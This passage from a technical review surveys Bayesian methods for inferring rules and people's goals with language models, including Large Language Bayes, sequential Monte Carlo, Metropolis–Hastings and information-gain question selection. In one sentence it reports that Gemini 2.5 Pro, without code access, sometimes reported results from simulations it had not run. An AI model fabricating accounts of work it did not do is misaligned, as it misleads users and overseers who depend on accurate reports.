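Grouping doesn't make the prior accurate. Chan and Cotterell used six open language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and for all six, the group with the highest prior probability was correct far less often than that probability implied. The system stops asking questions once one group holds more than half the probability, so an overconfident prior can make it stop early with the wrong program. In most settings, the system still beat a language model that chose its own questions. With ten starting examples, the explicit calculation raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 30% to 42%, but Ministral-8B did worse with it.

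Intents can't be compared by running them on sample inputs, so a person or a language model has to judge whether, for example, "tidy up the report" and "fix the layout" mean the same thing.

### Likelihoods from code, predictions and ratings

Unlike an ordinary score, a likelihood must, for any single hypothesis, give all possible observations probabilities that add up to one. Ellis's code-based likelihood for number concepts does this by dividing a total probability of one among the numbers from 1 to 100.

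The condition matters most for vague hypotheses. Suppose the proposer writes "she wants some help with the report", and the scorer asks a language model to rate from 0 to 1 how well each hypothesis fits the pasted sales figures. The vague hypothesis fits anything the manager might do, so it could get a rating of 1, while "update the figures" gets 0.9. A real likelihood would have to spread the vague hypothesis's probability over everything she might do if she wanted help. If there were ten equally likely actions, pasting in figures would get 0.1, compared with 0.6 under "update the figures". The likelihood would then favour the specific hypothesis by six to one, even though its rating was lower.

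Even when code computes the likelihood, the probabilities of the possible answers can fail to add up to one. For the shape rules, Ellis imitated forgetting by raising the probabilities of older examples to a power below one. If a rule gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, taking square roots turns them into 0.95 and 0.32. These add up to 1.27, so the result is no longer strictly a likelihood. Also, if the language model translates a sentence into the wrong program, the scorer computes a likelihood for a different hypothesis.

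Many hypotheses about people can't be written as code. In a shopping task, Piriyakulkij and colleagues wanted their system to ask a customer questions to find out which product they were looking for. They had no general way to write a program that decides whether someone who wants a particular shampoo would give a particular answer. Instead, the system queries a language model for the likelihood of each answer, so the model in effect simulates the customer. If the answer can only be yes or no, it is easy to make the two probabilities add up to one. Free-form replies are harder because the system needs the probability of the customer's exact words, which some model providers don't release.

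Zhang, Lian and Li have a language model read a rule and predict the label of each example. A formula then gives the true label a probability of 0.95 if the prediction was right and 0.05 if it was wrong. With two possible labels, this is a real likelihood. But it depends on how this model applies the rule, so a good rule gets a poor score if the model makes mistakes in following it.

For physical actions, a planner like the one used for the key-and-gem puzzles also gives real probabilities if the model of how people choose is right.

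### Large Language Bayes

In *Large Language Bayes*, Domke (2025) built a system in which the prior is how likely a language model is to write each hypothesis, so nobody has to compute it. The user describes a problem in plain words, supplies the data, and names the quantity to predict. The language model then writes many probabilistic programs. Each program is a complete statistical model that specifies some hidden quantities, how probable their values are, and how they produce the data, so every hypothesis comes with its own likelihood.

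The prior of a program m, given the user's text t, is p(m | t), the probability that the language model writes m after reading t. The probability that the program gives to the data x, averaged over its hidden quantities, is p(x | m). Importance sampling multiplies the two and divides by the probability of drawing the program, which is p(m | t) again:

w(m) = p(m | t) × p(x | m) / p(m | t) = p(x | m)

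The prior cancels, so each program's weight depends only on how well it accounts for the data. The prior still has an effect, because the sample tends to contain more copies of programs that the language model is more likely to write, and each copy gets its own weight.

The cancellation is useful because p(m | t) is often unavailable. Some companies keep their models' probabilities private. Even when they don't, p(m | t) is hard to compute if the language model first describes its approach in words, which Domke found improved the programs. The same program could follow many different descriptions, so computing its total probability would require summing over all of them.

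For most problems, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, wrote 1,024 programs. The system discarded those that didn't work, analysed the data with each of the others and combined their predictions. In one problem, a user had recorded rain on 8 of 22 days, including the last three, and wanted to predict the next day. Programs that treated the days as independent predicted a chance of rain near 0.36, while those that linked each day to the one before predicted a chance near 0.67. The plain average of the programs' predictions was 0.57. The weighted average was 0.79 because one program that linked several days together received almost all the weight.

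Weighting did not always make much difference. In problems about opinion polls and city temperatures, the weighted answer was not obviously better than a plain average. In the hardest problem, about the density of gold along a rod, the language model wrote 16,384 programs, of which only 192 worked with the smaller dataset and 71 with the larger one. Even so, the weighted answer was clearly better than the plain average with the larger dataset.

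A coin problem shows how much the number of near-identical programs can matter. The user was almost certain that a coin was a standard penny, and then got 14 heads in 20 flips. The two programs with the highest weights, about 0.036 each, allowed for a slightly unfair coin. But several hundred near-copies of a program that assumed an almost perfectly fair coin, with weights of about 0.0032 each, together determined the answer. If the system had merged the near-copies and given the merged program the weight of one, each of the two better-fitting programs would have counted eleven times as much as the whole group. In Domke's method, the copies are supposed to count, because their number reflects how strongly the user's description favours a fair coin. But it also reflects how this language model tends to write programs about coins.

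The method works poorly when the language model rarely writes the programs that best explain the data, because it then takes a very large sample to include them. The weights also assume that at least one sampled program is adequate. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) tries to avoid this assumption by weighting programs differently.

### The same model in different units

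For most programs, Domke's system cannot compute p(x | m) exactly, so it uses a lower bound, which should not exceed the true value. Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, showed that this bound depends on how the hidden quantities are written in the program, though the true value does not.

The main test case is a standard dataset of measured effects in eight schools. Suppose the average effect is 5 points and schools typically differ from that average by 4. If one school's true effect is 13 points, one program can store 13, while another can store 2, the number of typical differences above the average, and compute 5 + 2 × 4 = 13 to get the effect in points. Both programs use the same measured data, in points, and make the same predictions. This is like choosing between metres and feet, except that the size of the unit, the typical difference between schools,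 is itself unknown.

The trouble arises because that unit, the typical difference, is unknown. To calculate the bound, the system approximates the plausible values of the hidden quantities with a bell-shaped distribution. In the program that stores points, a small typical difference forces all eight effects close to the average, while a large one lets them spread out, so the plausible values form a funnel that a bell shape fits poorly. The program that stores multiples avoids the funnel. When its approximation fits better, its bound is higher and it gets more weight.

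Xu checked that the two programs matched to within rounding error. With a simple bell-shaped approximation, the program that stored multiples still received 6.1 times the weight of the other. With a closer reproduction of Domke's procedure, the ratio was 1.9 for the eight schools and 8.9 for a synthetic problem with 64 groups. Under the simple approximation, the program that stored the effects directly scored higher for some other kinds of data, so always preferring one form would not solve the problem.

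The error can change which hypothesis scores highest. Xu compared the program that stored points with nine simpler models that explained the data less well, and the simple approximation ranked eight of them above it.

Language models differ in which form they write. Xu collected 360 programs from six models on three problems of this type. Among programs that fit one of the two forms, GPT-4o-mini always stored the effects directly, Claude Opus 5 never did, and GPT-5.5 did so about half the time. A hypothesis could therefore gain or lose weight depending on which model wrote it. Xu classified these programs but did not run the full method on them, so the study doesn't show how often a final answer would change.

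The proposed repair is to write each program in both forms, check numerically that they match, and use the higher bound. This put all eight simpler models back below the program that stored points, but it covers only this kind of rewriting. Xu distinguishes this problem from the one with the coins, where extra copies of a program change the prior and people can disagree about whether that prior is good. Giving two weights to a single model is an error under any prior. Ellis's number concepts avoid this error because their likelihood is exact.

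### Language models as scorers

A simpler method is to give a language model the hypotheses and the evidence and ask it for the probabilities. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four simulated settings, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each prompt contained the formal rules of the setting, the possible goals (about 14 on average) and some of the actions someone had taken. The model had to give each goal a score between 0 and 1, and the scores had to add up to 1. An answer counted as correct if the true goal had the top score or tied for it.

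For comparison, the researchers used a method based on landmarks, which are actions that anyone pursuing a given goal must take. The method scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks that have already appeared.

| Scorer | Accuracy with 10% of actions seen | Accuracy with all actions seen |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
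| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% |

The early lead of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, is partly due to the marking, because with 10% of the actions it named an average of 4.9 goals as joint favourites, while the landmark method named 1.3. GPT-4o's scores added up to one, as posterior probabilities do, but it was no more accurate with all the evidence than with a tenth of it. Landmark fractions aren't probabilities and don't need to add up to one, yet they ranked the goals best once most of the actions were visible.

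The prompt made the models write their scores before their explanations, so the written reasoning could not affect the scores. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested what reasoning adds. In one setting, ProteinWorld, a model identifies an invented protein from experimental results. The prompt contains the prior and every distribution needed to compute the likelihoods, so the researchers could compare each answer with the correct posterior. In another, the model plays Twenty Questions about animals. Here the comparison uses the model's own probabilities for each answer, so it tests whether the model is consistent with itself.

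Without reasoning, all five open models tested drifted far from Bayes' rule in both settings. They ended up giving the true answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian program that chose its own experiments did. With reasoning, newer models came close to the exact posterior in the simpler version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, matched the exact program throughout. In Twenty Questions, its updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

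A harder version of ProteinWorld had no exact formula for the likelihood. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that the problem needed a simulation, but when it could not run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had not run. Given Python, it wrote a working simulation and performed as well as the exact program. Filbry and colleagues conclude that models like these may no longer need strict outside calculations, though they recommend keeping an explicit record of beliefs that people can inspect.

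This result solves only part of the manager's problem. A good reasoning model can multiply priors by likelihoods correctly, but nobody has supplied the numbers. Filbry and colleagues also found that a model's numbers may be inconsistent if it produces them separately. They asked three models for probabilities of related future events and checked for contradictions, such as giving a narrower outcome a higher probability than a broader one that includes it. When they asked each question in a separate chat, most combinations of model and rule produced contradictions in more than half the cases. When they asked all the questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in 10% of cases and Gemma-4-31B in one case out of 30. A scorer that sends each hypothesis to a language model in a separate chat may have the same problem.

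### Which parts are Bayesian

The scorer applies Bayes' rule regardless of what produced the hypotheses. A word-count penalty or a language model's probability can serve as a prior over sentences, but it gives a prior over intents only if the system adds up the probabilities of the different wordings of each intent. Code, planners and predicted answers can supply real likelihoods, subject to the assumptions built into them. Domke's weights follow from Bayes' rule, but using a bound in place of p(x | m) can break the rule's consistency. Zhang, Lian and Li's method keeps the step that accepts or rejects revisions but does not guarantee that the results converge to the posterior.

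Ratings of fit, landmark fractions and scores that a model writes on request can rank hypotheses well, but dividing them by their total doesn't turn them into a posterior. If the likelihoods in the manager's table had been ratings, the 76% would mean that updating the figures ranked first, but the program couldn't use it to decide whether that goal was probable enough to justify overwriting her numbers.

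## How are the hypotheses revised as new evidence arrives?

Suppose the manager pastes in the sales figures and then deletes the second page of the report. The program has four possible intents on its list. The most probable is "update the figures", at 76%, but none of the four explains both actions well. "Shorten the report and update its figures" would, but it isn't on the list because the language model wrote the list before she deleted the page.

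In sequential Monte Carlo, the program keeps a small set of hypotheses, called particles, each with a weight. Whenever new evidence arrives, it revises some of the particles, reweights all of them and resamples. It revises only some because generating a whole new list would lose any good hypotheses it had already found.

### Revise, reweight, resample

The program finds the particle that explains the two actions worst, "print copies", and asks the language model to revise it given the deleted page. The language model changes it to "shorten and update". The scorer then reweights the intents by multiplying each one's prior by the likelihoods of both actions. The new numbers, like the old ones, are invented.

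| Intent | Prior | Likelihood of pasting figures | Likelihood of deleting the page | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofread | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 2% |
| Shorten | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0075 | 37% |
| Update the figures | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.0024 | 12% |
| Shorten and update | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0100 | 49% |

Without the revision, "shorten" would have had 73%, and the program would probably have left the old figures in the report.

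To resample, the program draws four particles from this table, with each intent's chance equal to its weight. It might draw "shorten and update" twice and "shorten" and "update the figures" once each. Every particle then counts equally, because an intent's weight is now represented by its number of copies. Resampling directs later effort towards plausible intents, but it can lose less likely ones. There is a 92% chance that none of the four draws is "proofread". If that happens and the manager then corrects a spelling mistake, "proofread" comes back only if the language model writes it again.

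*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the method called LLM-SMC-S. A standard sequential Monte Carlo sampler makes a random change to every particle. When the particles are sentences, each change would require a call to a language model, even for particles that already fit the evidence. LLM-SMC-S leaves the best particles unchanged and has the language model revise only those with the lowest likelihood, given the latest observation.

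In one run, the system was looking for a hidden rule about coloured blocks and held the particle "There must be a blue block". Then an arrangement with a blue block touching a green one broke the hidden rule. The language model rewrote the particle as "there must be a blue block touching a red block", which fitted all the evidence so far.

The program pools the old particles with the rewrites and draws new particles from the pool, with each member equally likely to be chosen. It then weights the new particles and resamples them.

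### What the weights guarantee

Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues prove a proposition about these weights. Let γ(h) be a hypothesis's prior times its likelihood on the evidence so far, and γ′(h) the same product with the new observation included. Let q(h′) be the probability that the proposal step produces h′, given the current particles and the evidence. If the n current particles hᵢ have weights wᵢ, a new particle h′ gets the weight

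w′ = [ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ × γ′(h′) × r(hᵢ | h′) / γ(hᵢ) ] / q(h′)

Here r is a "reverse" distribution over which old particle h′ might have come from. The researchers chose an r that gives every string up to a maximum length the same probability, so the terms for the old particles add up to the same total for every h′. New particles therefore differ only in γ′(h′)/q(h′), the importance-sampling weight. The program is equally likely to draw any member of its pool, so q is also the same for every member, and the weight is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of all the evidence, as in the manager's table.

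The proposition concerns a property called proper weighting. It holds if, for any function f,

E[w × f(h)] = Z × E_posterior[f(h)]

where Z is the sum of γ over every possible hypothesis. Take an f that equals 1 for intents that call for changing the report's wording and 0 for the rest. The right-hand side is then Z times the posterior probability that the manager wants the wording changed. The left-hand side is the weight that falls on such intents, averaged over everything random in the procedure. According to the proposition, if proper weighting holds for γ before an observation, it holds for γ′ afterwards.

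This holds on average, so a single run with a few particles can still be far off. Dividing the weights by their total, as the program does, also introduces a bias that shrinks as the number of particles grows.

The proof also requires q(h′) to be above zero wherever γ′(h′) is, which is known as the support condition. To average over the random draws, the proof multiplies each hypothesis's weight by q(h′), which cancels the q(h′) in the weight's denominator and leaves a sum over all hypotheses. This cancellation works only for hypotheses that the program could have drawn. LLM-SMC-S doesn't meet the condition because the word-count prior gives every sentence some probability and many sentences outside the pool fit the evidence, but q is zero for all of them.

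As run, the algorithm approximates the posterior restricted to its pool. Suppose intents outside the pool hold 30% of the manager's true posterior. The average total weight then falls 30% short of Z. When the program divides by the total, it scales up the probability of every intent in the pool by 1/0.7, or about 1.4, so the output doesn't show the shortfall.

In theory, giving every string a tiny chance of being drawn would easily meet the condition. A sentence with a one-in-a-million chance would then get an enormous weight whenever it was drawn, and the average over all runs would be correct, but almost every individual run would look the same as before.

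A smaller gap concerns q, whose exact value the formula needs. The researchers set the language model to give the same rewrites for the same input, but then randomly dropped some of them because this helped in practice. They note that without this step, the pool would be fully predictable.

### Hidden rules about blocks and machines

The researchers tested LLM-SMC-S on Zendo, a game about finding a hidden rule. The player sees one arrangement of blocks that follows the rule, then builds seven more and learns after each whether it follows the rule. Finally, the player judges eight new arrangements, half of which follow the rule. The system read the arrangements as text. GPT-4 Turbo proposed the rules, and GPT-3.5 translated them into code. The system's score is the total probability it gives to the correct answers, so random guessing earns 4 out of 8 on average.

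The other test, ActiveACRE, comes from a task in developmental psychology. A machine makes a noise whenever at least one of certain objects, called blickets, is on it. The player sees eight objects set off the machine together, tries seven combinations, and then predicts the result for every possible combination. Nobody tells the player what kind of rule to look for.

| Method | Zendo score (out of 8) | ActiveACRE tasks solved perfectly |
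|---|---|---|
| People | 5.26 | not tested |
| Language model playing alone | 4.60 | 0% |
| New list each round, hard rules | 6.01 | 10% |
| New list each round with refinement, hard rules | 6.18 | 15% |
| LLM-SMC-S, hard rules | 6.55 | 35% |
| New list each round, fuzzy rules | 4.57 | 0% |
| LLM-SMC-S, fuzzy rules | 5.35 | 15% |

The ActiveACRE figures come from only 20 tasks, so 35% is seven of them. On Zendo, revising hypotheses beat starting afresh only when the system called the language model more than once per round. With one call, which yields 15 hypotheses, LLM-SMC-S scored 6.15 and the new-list method 6.16. With five calls, they scored 6.55 and 6.01, and with ten calls, 6.38 and 6.18. The language model that played alone dates from 2023 or 2024, and a current one might do much better.

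### Why fuzzy rules fit people and hard rules win

A hard rule predicts every result with certainty, so a single contradiction eliminates it. A fuzzy rule allows exceptions, at rates given by two numbers, δ (delta) and ε (epsilon):

P(yes | arrangement, rule) = δ if the arrangement fits the rule, and 1 − ε if it doesn't

Before any evidence, δ averages 0.7 and ε averages 0.9. If an arrangement fits the rule but the answer is "no", the rule gave that answer a probability of 0.3, so the rule becomes less probable but is not ruled out.

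The hidden rules in Zendo have no exceptions, so eliminating a contradicted rule is correct. Fuzzy rules also lower the score after the learner has found the answer. With δ at 0.7 and ε at 0.9, a learner certain of the correct fuzzy rule would score 4 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.9 = 6.4, compared with 8 for the correct hard rule. LLM-SMC-S averaged more than 6.4 with hard rules.

People's answers look more like the fuzzy learner's. For each of ten rules, the researchers split the test arrangements into those that followed the rule and those that didn't, and compared accuracy on each group. LLM-SMC-S explained 57% of the variation in people's accuracy when it used fuzzy rules and only 10% when it used hard rules. The fuzzy version also gave people's individual answers a higher probability than the best earlier model, which its designers had fitted to these data. The hard version did far worse than either,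 because people often make mistakes and a hard rule gives zero probability to an answer that contradicts it.

Fuzzy rules with a new list each round explained only 5% of the variation, so fuzziness alone wasn't enough. The researchers suggest that people look for probabilistic rules because most regularities in life, such as "birds fly", have exceptions. Similarly, if the manager deleted the page by accident, a system with hard rules would discard every intent that doesn't involve shortening the report.

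### When the order of the evidence matters

The order in which people see examples affects their conclusions. Under Bayes' rule it shouldn't, because the posterior depends on the product of the examples' likelihoods, which is the same in any order. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues modelled an experiment by Thaker, Tenenbaum and Gershman in which people saw seven numbers one at a time and judged which other numbers belonged to the same concept. Some saw them in the order 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39, and others in the order 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31, 39.

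People who saw 31 early settled on numbers around 30 and mostly kept that idea when they later saw the multiples of three, while those who saw 31 late settled on multiples of three and ignored it. Psychologists call this anchoring, or garden-pathing when early evidence suggests an interpretation that later evidence undermines.

The system, which also uses LLM-SMC-S, reproduced both patterns, and its design suggests why. After 30, 31 and 33, the number 31 counts heavily against "multiples of three". Resampling may remove every copy of that rule before 24 and 21 arrive, and the language model would then be revising rules about numbers near 30. If 31 comes sixth, most particles already carry "multiples of three", and the scorer can treat 31 as a mislabelled example.

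Fewer particles should make anchoring stronger, since a rule with few copies is easier to lose. Thaker and colleagues found stronger anchoring when people had to memorise three other numbers during the task. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues imitated this distraction by cutting the number of particles from 70 to 20, which also strengthened anchoring. Their model fitted people's answers better than the one Thaker and colleagues built for the experiment, and it used less computation.

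For 100 of the list-transforming rules in the same study, the researchers also compared how people's and the models' accuracy rose from one example to the next. LLM-SMC-S matched people's learning curve most closely for 70 of these rules. For about half of the other 30, the closest match was the hand-built search, and for the rest it was a version of the system that processed all the examples at once.

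Order effects are a fault in an assistant, although they are a success for a model of human learning. The program's estimate of what the manager wants could depend on whether she pasted the figures before or after deleting the page, even though the two actions mean the same in either order. More particles would reduce this effect but require more calls to the language model.

### Accepting or rejecting one revision at a time

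Metropolis–Hastings revises a single hypothesis repeatedly. At each step, the language model suggests a replacement h′ for the current hypothesis h, and the program accepts it with probability

α = min(1, [P(d | h′) × P(h′)] / [P(d | h) × P(h)] × q(h | h′) / q(h′ | h))

The left-hand fraction compares the two hypotheses by likelihood times prior. The right-hand fraction compares the chance that the language model would suggest h when shown h′ with the chance that it would suggest h′ when shown h. If the program rejects the replacement, it keeps h. Over a long run, the share of time it spends on each hypothesis should match that hypothesis's posterior probability.

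Just after the manager pasted the figures, prior times likelihood was 0.020 for "proofread" and 0.120 for "update the figures". Suppose the language model suggests "update the figures" 30% of the time when shown "proofread", and suggests "proofread" 10% of the time when shown "update the figures". The ratio for the move to "update the figures" is (0.120/0.020) × (0.1/0.3) = 2, so the program always accepts it. The ratio for the move back is 1/2, so the program accepts it half the time.

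If the program already visits hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probabilities, it moves to "update the figures" at a rate of 0.020 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.006 and moves back at a rate of 0.120 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.006. Because these rates are equal, the proportions continue to match the posterior. This property is called detailed balance.

Zhang, Lian and Li, whose system accepts or rejects revisions by fit alone, use a shorter ratio:

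α = min(1, P(d | h′) / P(d | h))

Without the prior and proposal ratios, the program still always accepts "update the figures", but accepts the move back only 0.05/0.6, or 8%, of the time. In the long run, it spends 36 times as long on "update the figures" as on "proofread", when the correct ratio is six. The 36 is the likelihood ratio of 12 multiplied by the language model's threefold preference for suggesting "update the figures". The prior, which favoured proofreading two to one, has no effect. The researchers also compute the likelihood on a different batch of ten examples at each step, so an unlucky batch can make a good rule score below a worse one.

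*BayesPrompt* (2026), which uses the full ratio to search for prompts, states that the guarantee also requires the chain to be irreducible, meaning that it can eventually get from any text to any other, and aperiodic, meaning that it doesn't cycle at fixed intervals. A language model that samples freely gives almost any sentence some tiny probability, so the chain can meet these conditions and still take impractically long to reach a particular sentence.

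Choosing how much data the proposer sees involves a similar trade-off. According to *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024), if a language model proposes ideas without seeing the data, the updates can be valid, but many of the ideas are irrelevant and the program rejects most of them. If the model sees all the data, its suggestions are much better, but treating them as draws from the posterior is risky because that approximation becomes inaccurate as the data grow.

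*Textual Bayes* (Ross, Vouitsis and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the terms in the acceptance ratio. Its hypotheses are prompts that tell a language model how to answer questions, and its evidence is a set of questions with known answers. A person writes down what a good prompt should contain, and the prior is the probability that a language model given those constraints would write the prompt. Another language model criticises the current prompt and suggests a better one. When a commercial model doesn't provide the probabilities needed for the ratio, the researchers take them from an open model.

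Their procedure is still approximate, and they acknowledge that its samples will deviate from the true posterior. They estimate the likelihood of the whole training set by raising the likelihood of a single example to a power tuned for performance, and they sample one chain of reasoning instead of averaging over all of them. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the method answered 15.0% correctly, compared with 9.0% for a fixed prompt and 12.6% for the best alternative, all low scores by current standards. On short factual questions, the difference in accuracy was within the margin of error (48.6% against 47.8%), but the system's confidence was closer to its actual accuracy, with an average error of 15.4 percentage points instead of 18.0.

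Rejecting revisions is useful even without the guarantee. On the even-sum task, Zhang, Lian and Li's system with ten particles was right 97.2% of the time when it could reject revisions and 75.0% when it had to accept every one. Without rejection, a bad revision can replace a good rule, and the system has no way to recover it.

The researchers' sequential Monte Carlo version achieved the perfect score on this task, while the Metropolis–Hastings version averaged 90.6%. An oracle that used the test results to choose the best of the five independently trained rules also reached 100%. The right rule was therefore among the five, but giving them equal votes lowered the score.

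The sequential Monte Carlo version first raises each likelihood to the power 1/β, with β falling from 10 to 1 during training. At β = 10, a rule that explains the evidence 12 times as well gets only 1.3 times the weight, so lucky early results don't eliminate the alternatives. The program resamples only when a few particles dominate, as measured by the effective sample size, 1/Σw². For the manager's four intents after she pasted the figures, the effective sample size is 1.6, below the threshold of half the number of particles. After resampling, the language model makes small edits to the better particles and larger edits to the worse ones. Zhang, Lian and Li describe the weighting as pragmatic, not as a formal sequential Monte Carlo sampler. Both versions took about 15 times as long as a single run, and the tests used one language model on small artificial tasks.

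All these methods assume that the truth stays the same while the evidence comes in, but the manager might change her mind halfway through. *State-Space Modeling in Natural Language* describes a model for situations that change, such as the course of a patient's disease in clinical notes. Its hidden states are short text descriptions, and a language model predicts how one state leads to the next. The results are preliminary.

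### Choosing what to ask next

The program could also ask the manager a question. A standard way to choose one is expected information gain, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, H = −Σ P × log₂ P, which is zero when one possibility is certain and grows as probability spreads out. The expected information gain of a question x with possible answers y is the average drop in entropy over the hypotheses:

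EIG(x) = H[P(h)] − E_y[H[P(h | y, x)]]

The same quantity can be computed from the answers:

EIG(x) = H[P(y | x)] − E_h[H[P(y | h, x)]]

The left-hand term measures how unpredictable the answer is now, and the right-hand term measures how unpredictable it would still be if the program knew which hypothesis was true.

Just after the manager pasted the figures, the program could ask "Do you want the figures updated?" It expects a yes with probability 0.76, and the answer would settle whether the manager wants this, so the question has an expected information gain of about 0.8 bits. "Do you want copies printed?" has an expected gain of only about 0.1 bits, because the answer is almost certainly no. The answer to "Have you had lunch?" is uncertain, but it is just as uncertain under every intent, so the question gives no information about what the manager wants.

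In LLM-SMC-S, a language model proposes experiments and the program picks the one with the highest expected information gain under its current particles. Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues tested each part of this on Zendo with hard rules. The score was 4.72 when the language model chose the experiments itself, 5.84 when a hand-written random generator supplied them, and 6.55 with the full method. It was also 6.55 when the random generator supplied ten candidates and the program chose among them by information gain. The language model was good at proposing rules, but the experiments it proposed were no better as candidates than random ones.

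In *BED-LLM* (2025), Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues found a similar pattern in another game, Twenty Questions, with one language model asking the questions and another answering them. The system writes a varied set of hypotheses, discards those that contradict earlier answers and gives the rest equal probability. It then writes candidate questions and asks the one with the highest expected information gain. The table shows how many of the 100 targets in each category GPT-4o found.

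| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model asks directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Language model picks from the candidate questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Calculation without discarding contradicted hypotheses | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Calculation using only the unpredictability of the answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Full method | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Choosing questions by calculation beat relying on the language model's judgment in every category. But the calculation made results worse for animals and things when it included hypotheses that earlier answers had ruled out. In the shopping task, which has a fixed list of products, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues likewise found that questions chosen by information gain were more likely to find the customer's product than questions chosen by a language model.

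Newer studies suggest why language models choose poor tests. In a classic experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people learn that 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule and try other triples to discover it. Many guess "even numbers increasing by two" and test 8, 10, 12, which fits both their guess and the real rule, "any increasing numbers". *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave games like this to eleven language models and found the same habit of testing examples that the model expected to fit. Among the six models that reasoned at length, instructions to consider opposites raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

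*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with categories of things. A model might see three vertebrates when the hidden rule was "animals". GPT-5.2-Chat, the best of twelve models, found the rule in 75% of games and expected only 27% of its tests to succeed. The models without extended reasoning expected 66% to 82% of their tests to succeed, and the best of them found the rule in 41% of games. Reasoning did not always help, since GPT-5-Nano, a small reasoning model, found the rule in only 12%.

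Expected information gain avoids this habit if the program's hypotheses include the right alternatives. Suppose "vertebrates" and "animals" are equally probable. Proposing three more vertebrates has an expected gain of zero because both rules predict a yes, while proposing three insects has an expected gain of one bit. If "vertebrates" is the only particle left, however, its probability is 1 and every test has an expected gain of zero, so the formula doesn't favor the insects that would expose the mistake.

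The formula is also limited because it looks only one question ahead. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that the best sequence may begin with a question that reveals little by itself but makes a later one more useful. That study trained a reasoning model with information gain as the reward, so that the model would ask good questions without doing the calculation. The model gathered information better, and the improvement carried over to new domains and to a different kind of task. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) instead trained language models to imitate a Bayesian program that chose its questions by information gain, and found no transfer from one task to another.

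## How are a person's goals inferred this way?

Most of the experiments so far gave a system labelled examples and asked it to find the rule behind them. People don't label their actions, so a program that infers a person's goals has to estimate how probable all their actions and words would be under each possible goal.

### Inferring a goal from actions

For actions, inverse planning gets the estimate from a planner, which works out how someone with a given goal would go about reaching it. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, apply the formula for roughly rational choice to planning, with costs in place of rewards:

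P(action | state, goal) = exp(−β × cost(action)) / Σ exp(−β × cost(action′))

The cost of an action is the estimated length of the shortest route that starts with that action and reaches the goal, and the sum is over every action available in that state. As before, β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

The program was tested on Block Words, a game in which a player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word from top to bottom and an observer tries to guess the word. Suppose the player has stacked an I on an N on a K, so "pink" seems likely. Then the player puts a T on the P. Someone spelling "pink" would have to take the T off again before moving the P onto the stack, so "pink" becomes much less probable.

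As an invented example, suppose the T had been sitting on an L, so the player could also be spelling "link". Count each move of a block as 1. Putting the P on the I finishes "pink" in one move, while putting the T on the P begins a three-move route to that word. Putting the T on the P also frees the L, which begins a two-move route to "link", and no route to "link" is shorter. The player has eight possible moves, and with β = 1 the formula gives putting the T on the P a probability of 6% under "pink" and 33% under "link". If the two words were equally probable before the move, "link" now has a probability of 85%.

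The planner also has a limited budget at each step, so the model allows for people who don't think far ahead. This idea comes from *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which describes a program meant to infer goals from inefficient attempts as well as efficient ones.

Planning takes time for every goal on the list, and the list can be long even in a small game. The nine to eleven blocks in a round of Block Words could spell between 145 and 807 English words. Open-ended Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), the program that Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues built, therefore plans for only a few words at a time. After each move, a proposer suggests N new words that would complete something the player has built. The program works out how probable all the player's moves so far would be for each new word, and gives the word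 this weight:

w(word) = P(word) × P(all moves so far | word) / q(word | latest move)

The program also keeps the words from earlier rounds and multiplies the weight of each by the probability of the latest move. Then it resamples the whole collection down to N words, as in sequential Monte Carlo.

Unlike LLM-SMC-S, SIPS can divide by a real proposal probability, q. Its proposer is a small model of which letters tend to follow which in English words, not a large language model. It first tries to complete the tower the player last added to. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, it considers whether the player was trying to reach a block underneath, and otherwise it picks a tower at random. The prior comes from how common words are in ordinary text, but the researchers had to flatten those frequencies a good deal because people expect a wider range of words in a word game than in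 everyday writing.

### How SIPS compares with people

A hundred people each watched 8 of 16 scenarios. The video paused at several points so participants could type in as many guesses as they liked and remove any that no longer seemed likely. The bonus for each correct answer was divided by the number of guesses, which discouraged long lists.

The researchers compared SIPS with exact inference, which planned for every word the blocks could spell, and with guessing alone, which used the proposer's words without any planning. SIPS and guessing alone each worked with ten words at a time. The first table shows how much each method's guesses overlapped with people's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much people's guesses overlapped with one another's.

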